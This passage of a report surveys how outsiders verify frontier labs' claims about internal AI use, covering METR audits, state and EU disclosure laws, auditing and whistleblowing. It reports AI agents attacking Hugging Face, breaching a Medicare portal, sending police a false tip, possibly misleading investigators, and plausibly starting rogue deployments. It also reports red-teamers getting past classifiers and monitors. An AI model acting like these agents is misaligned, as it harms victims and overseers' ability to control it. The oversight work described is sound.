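Some testers get access to models and safeguards that the public can't use. Anthropic and OpenAI gave non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests or answers, to the UK government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. Charnock and colleagues report that the testers found ways past the filters, including universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, and that the companies used the results to strengthen the filters. Such tests are good evidence about the filters but don't show what a lab's own staff do with its models.

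METR has come closest to examining internal deployment. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let it test the strongest models they had in-house and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they produce before acting. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

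METR disclosed that the companies could not veto the report but could remove non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the project unannounced, so readers would not know if a fifth lab had joined and then dropped out.

METR also acknowledged that it avoided comparing companies and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It depends on good relations with the labs, since they can refuse to work with it again. Its criticisms are therefore stronger evidence than its omissions. If its report doesn't mention a problem at a company, that is only weak evidence that the company doesn't have it.

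After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other, and interviews with nine researchers. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

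OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out this set's limitations, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a much simpler search. To check how complete the new set was, they drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant message activity. Other outsiders could use this method whenever a company hands over records it selected itself.

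The investigators could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not take it directly from the company's systems. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

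OpenAI also set the period under review, June 26 to July 13, and the investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, or whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. The Medicare breach had happened a week before that period began. OpenAI had documented it by August 12, and the investigators made their last visit on August 15 and 16, but the agreed questions would not have led them to it. Their report appeared on August 26, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to the Australian government. METR had stated the report's scope clearly, but the report was not a full account of OpenAI's troubles that summer.

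The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR says a thorough investigation would need: the ability to run all the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the investigators got the interviews and most of the transcripts.

The most direct evidence of how well labs monitor their AI agents comes from outsiders who tried to evade the monitoring. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had also spent three weeks doing this at OpenAI, with similar results. These exercises show that both systems had gaps the companies had missed, but they can't show how often an agent has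 evaded monitoring through one, and the labs themselves may not know.

### Routes and delays

| Fact | How it became public | Delay | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breached the Medicare portal, June 18–19 | OpenAI emailed the agency, then the prime minister announced it | 12 weeks to the agency, 14 to the public | The agency confirmed the vulnerability, and a minister released the emails |
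| Claude sent police a false tip, July 18 | Anthropic told the police | 81 days | The police confirmed the tip |
| Agents tried to hack three data providers, May and June | Transluce searched public scan records | 3 to 4 months | Transluce published the data |
| 19 incidents at OpenAI, January to October | OpenAI's disclosure page | Often months, ten days at most for the latest | Hard where OpenAI names no victim |
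| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's disclosure | Under 3 weeks | METR read about 1,300 transcripts |
| Internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, February to March | METR's report | About 2 months | METR tested the models itself |
| Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code, September | Securities filing | About a month | No published check of the figure |
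| Many employees doubt that the strongest models are safe to release | Unnamed sources told Axios | Unknown | No published staff survey |

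## Rules, audits and whistleblower channels that make claims checkable

The public learned of most of the 2026 incidents at frontier labs because the labs chose to disclose them. New laws require labs to disclose some facts. A required disclosure can still be false or uninformative, so outsiders also need someone with the access and the motive to check it. So far, lawmakers have done more to require disclosures than to ensure that anyone checks them.

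### Reporting laws in three states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places most duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

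When a large developer releases a model, it has to publish a summary of its risk assessments. It doesn't have to do this for a model that it keeps for its own staff, because the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. It sends summaries of its assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office has to restrict access to these summaries, and nobody can obtain them under the state's public records law.

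An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public and set the maximum penalty at $10 million instead of $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

New York and Illinois have copied most of California's law. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, although Illinois will not require published frameworks or audits until 2028.

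New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* give labs less time to report an incident than California does. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets reporting deadlines that depend on the type of harm. It is part of a voluntary code of practice that labs can sign to comply with the European Union's AI Act.

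| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the lab has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours, as in New York | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What labs report about internal use | Summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of risk assessments | How they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models |
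| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The EU's AI Office |
| Maximum fine for a false statement | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a lab that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

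The states' deadlines apply to fewer incidents than one might expect. All three laws recognize the same four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a person dies or suffers an injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
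- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal injured nobody, as far as anyone knows, and did far less than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI would probably have had to report it under these laws only if the agent had also deceived the company in the way the fourth definition describes. Many other incidents that labs disclosed in 2026 would probably fall outside the definitions too.

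The deadlines also start only when the lab finds out about an incident, which gives labs a reason not to search their own records. A 72-hour rule would not have helped OpenAI find the Medicare breach sooner, but it could have led the company to tell the Australian agency sooner.

Outsiders will see very little of what labs report. States will publish only anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A reader may learn, for example, that California reviewed four incidents, but not which labs they happened at.

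All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a lab manages it. They also forbid large developers to mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and a statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt. That exemption could protect a lab whose executives did not know what its engineers knew, if their ignorance was reasonable.

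A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, so it is a weak deterrent, though a lawsuit might worry a lab more. Labs can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted versions for five years. An attorney general who sued could compare the published and unredacted versions. A lab's statement that it follows its framework therefore deserves more weight than an ordinary press release, but a lab can easily comply with a framework that is vague.

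Outsiders will learn little about military use from these laws, which exclude lawful federal government activity from the definition of catastrophic risk. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

### The European code

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the EU's code but Meta has not. Signatories must give the AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models by the time the model goes on the market, and they can redact it only where national security law requires them to. The office therefore sees more than any American state does about the tasks a lab gives its models.

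The report also has to include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test of the model. This should keep a lab from choosing which examples the office sees, as OpenAI chose the first transcripts it gave METR's investigators.

Like California's public summaries, these reports are due when a model goes on the market, so a lab may not have to write one for a model it never sells. The incident rules are broader than the American ones. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone was hurt. If the Medicare breach counted as serious, OpenAI would have had to report it within about five days of documenting it. But the report would have gone to officials in Brussels, who might not have told Australia.

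Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) dates the AI Office's enforcement powers to August 2, 2026. The office can now demand documents and access to models for testing, and fine companies that break the rules. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover would face a maximum fine of €600 million. Labs therefore risk a far larger fine for misleading the office than for misleading California.

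It runs that risk only if someone notices. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission also says it still prefers informal talks with companies, which seldom leave a public record.

### What labs could reveal about internal use

None of these rules specifies in much detail what a lab should reveal about its internal use of AI. Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions about what the models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. They want labs to answer every 90 days, or sooner if something important changes, and would start with four of the questions:

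1. What worrying behaviour does the lab watch for, and what will it do if it sees some?
2. How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The fourth question is the most useful to outsiders because it is the only one that requires a number. A lab could answer the third truthfully with a long list of safeguards, some of which hardly work. If it answers the fourth by saying that experts review 80 percent of changes, an auditor can check that figure by sampling changes and counting those that experts reviewed.

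Labs have reasonable objections to answering. A rival that learned how much computing power a lab gives its internal models might infer that a new model was coming and speed up its own research. A description of the lab's monitoring could help hackers, or the monitored models themselves, evade it. Charnock and colleagues reply that labs can publish summaries, delay sensitive facts, and give the details to regulators or auditors in confidence. They also point out that a lab can explain how it trains a model to behave well without revealing how it detects misbehavior.

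This answers the objection about secrecy well, but the public has to trust whoever reads the details. It works less well against another problem they raise, that a lab expecting to publish its findings may avoid looking for bad ones. Confidential reporting reduces that temptation, but the lab may not want regulators to see bad findings either.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the answers. They think labs have only weak incentives to mislead, since a false answer would remain on record and could embarrass the lab later. That seems optimistic, because a false answer can embarrass a lab only if the truth comes out some other way, and much of what happens inside labs never becomes public.

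### Auditors and who pays them

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts use non-public information to check what labs claim about safety and security. The auditors would examine a whole company, including the AI it uses internally, rather than one model at a time. Depending on the audit, they might interview staff and see a model's internals, training records, computing budgets and minutes of safety decisions. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

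The proposal ranks audits by AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies:

- **AAL-1** is the best that outside assessors achieve today. They rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly speak only about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more access, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading labs to reach it soon.
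- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

A company can therefore pass an AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit by hiding something well. Readers of an audit report should check its level before its conclusion, and then its date, because labs often change their models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding expire when those conditions are no longer met.

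Auditors who depend on a company for their income may not want to find fault with it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million in 2000 for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI.

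In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on a random half of the factories in their trial. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the change in payment alone.

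How much readers can learn from a passed audit depends on how often the auditor passes labs that don't follow their own frameworks. Suppose half of labs follow their frameworks, and 95 percent of those pass their audits. If a friendly auditor also passes 80 percent of the labs that don't, a pass raises the probability that a lab follows its framework from 50 percent to only 54 percent. If a strict auditor passes 20 percent of them, a pass raises it to 83 percent.

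Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer may ban copying or note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

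State officials also get a redacted copy, so they may know no more about a sensitive finding than the public does. The company still chooses its auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year. A company that skips the audit can face a fine of up to $1 million, but the Act sets no fine for an auditor who signs a false report. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law's rules on frameworks and reports, a narrower question than whether its models are safe.

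Even an unpaid auditor can depend on a lab, as METR does for access. A law that gives auditors a right of access, such as the Illinois law, makes the profession as a whole less dependent on labs, but an auditor that a lab can replace is no less dependent on that lab.

The federal government is relying on voluntary promises. The White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone knows what standards the auditors will apply.

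An announcement in January that all six companies have hired auditors will be good evidence that they kept this promise, because a named auditor could contradict them. But it will be very weak evidence about how they use AI. To judge that, outsiders would need to know what the auditors can see, whether they can publish their findings, and whether a company can dismiss them for doing so.

### Protection for employees who report problems

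An employee may know about a problem that no auditor has thought to look for, but until recently some labs made it risky to talk. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's shares, and OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. The lack of much criticism from them before then is therefore poor evidence that they had no complaints.

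In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because these focus on illegal activity and many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. They asked labs to drop non-disparagement agreements about risks, create anonymous channels to their boards and to regulators, and not punish staff who went public after other channels had failed.

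California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

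Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on what they have done about it. Every quarter, they must share reports with directors and officers, except any director or officer whom the report accuses.

SB 53's whistleblower protection has large gaps. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, but it mostly covers reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 does not protect talking to journalists, so the people who told Axios about unreleased models could not have relied on it for those conversations.

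The Illinois law has similar protections. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against people who report violations in good faith. New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

Europe's code of practice lists not retaliating against staff as one sign of a healthy attitude to risk, not as a firm duty. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter thought existing legal protections were too limited and urged the AI Office to open its own channel for reports. The Commission opened one in November 2025.

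Outsiders cannot yet judge whether employees use these protections, because California's attorney general will publish the first anonymized summary of their reports no earlier than January 1, 2027, and the reports themselves are exempt from the public records law. A low number of reports could mean that the labs are behaving well, that staff do not trust the channel or that few people qualify to use it. It would be easier to interpret a high number, because employees risk their careers by reporting and lose SB 53's protection if they lack reasonable cause for their claims.

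Reporting to the attorney general has an advantage over leaking to a newspaper because the attorney general can investigate and sue, but outsiders may never hear about the report.

### Checking the chips as well as the people

Governments that agreed to limit AI would find each other's compliance harder to check than a company's claims, because a state can hide evidence and silence witnesses more effectively than a company can. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance, three that monitor AI chips and three that rely on people. All six are for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

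| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of what they compute | Some features are common, but using them against a hostile state needs more research |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research and new devices |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar sensors show how hard the chips are working | Needs research and trusted computers for the analysis |
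| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Nearly ready |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | In use for other purposes |

For example, a country might declare that a data center with 100,000 chips spent 90 days training one model and answering users' questions. That is 9 million chip-days of capacity, and the declared work accounts for 6 million. If the sensors' power readings imply that the chips were busy for 8.5 million, inspectors could ask what the other 2.5 million were used for. They would also rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared training on computers they trust. If the results did not match, the country's description of the training would probably be false.

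Sensors are no use at a data center that inspectors don't know about. To find one, inspectors need human sources, such as a builder who reports a strange project or a spy who traces a shipment of chips. Baker and colleagues would supplement these sources with satellite images, which they consider less robust. Inspectors can also use sensors to check what people report. If a whistleblower claims that a lab trained a secret model in March, the power readings for that month would support or undermine the claim.

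Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent. That is fair for some failures, since a flaw in a chip doesn't make a loyal employee more likely to keep quiet. But a government that controls a data center could tamper with its sensors and also tell its staff what to say to inspectors, so clean results from both would be less reassuring than if the two layers were independent.

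The hardware would show what the chips computed, and inspectors could use this to test a model's abilities. It would not show whether an officer reads a model's answer before acting on it. An army could also run a small targeting program on a few dozen chips, well below the scale the scheme covers. The consequences of a false declaration would depend on the agreement, which could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation. There is a precedent for this in nuclear arms control.

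Baker and colleagues think states could probably cheat the chip-level layers until researchers make substantial progress. The human layers could start sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each of 50 insiders has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 39 percent. With 500 insiders, it is over 99 percent. If fear of prison cuts each person's chance to one in 10,000, the chance that at least one of 500 insiders reports it falls to 5 percent.
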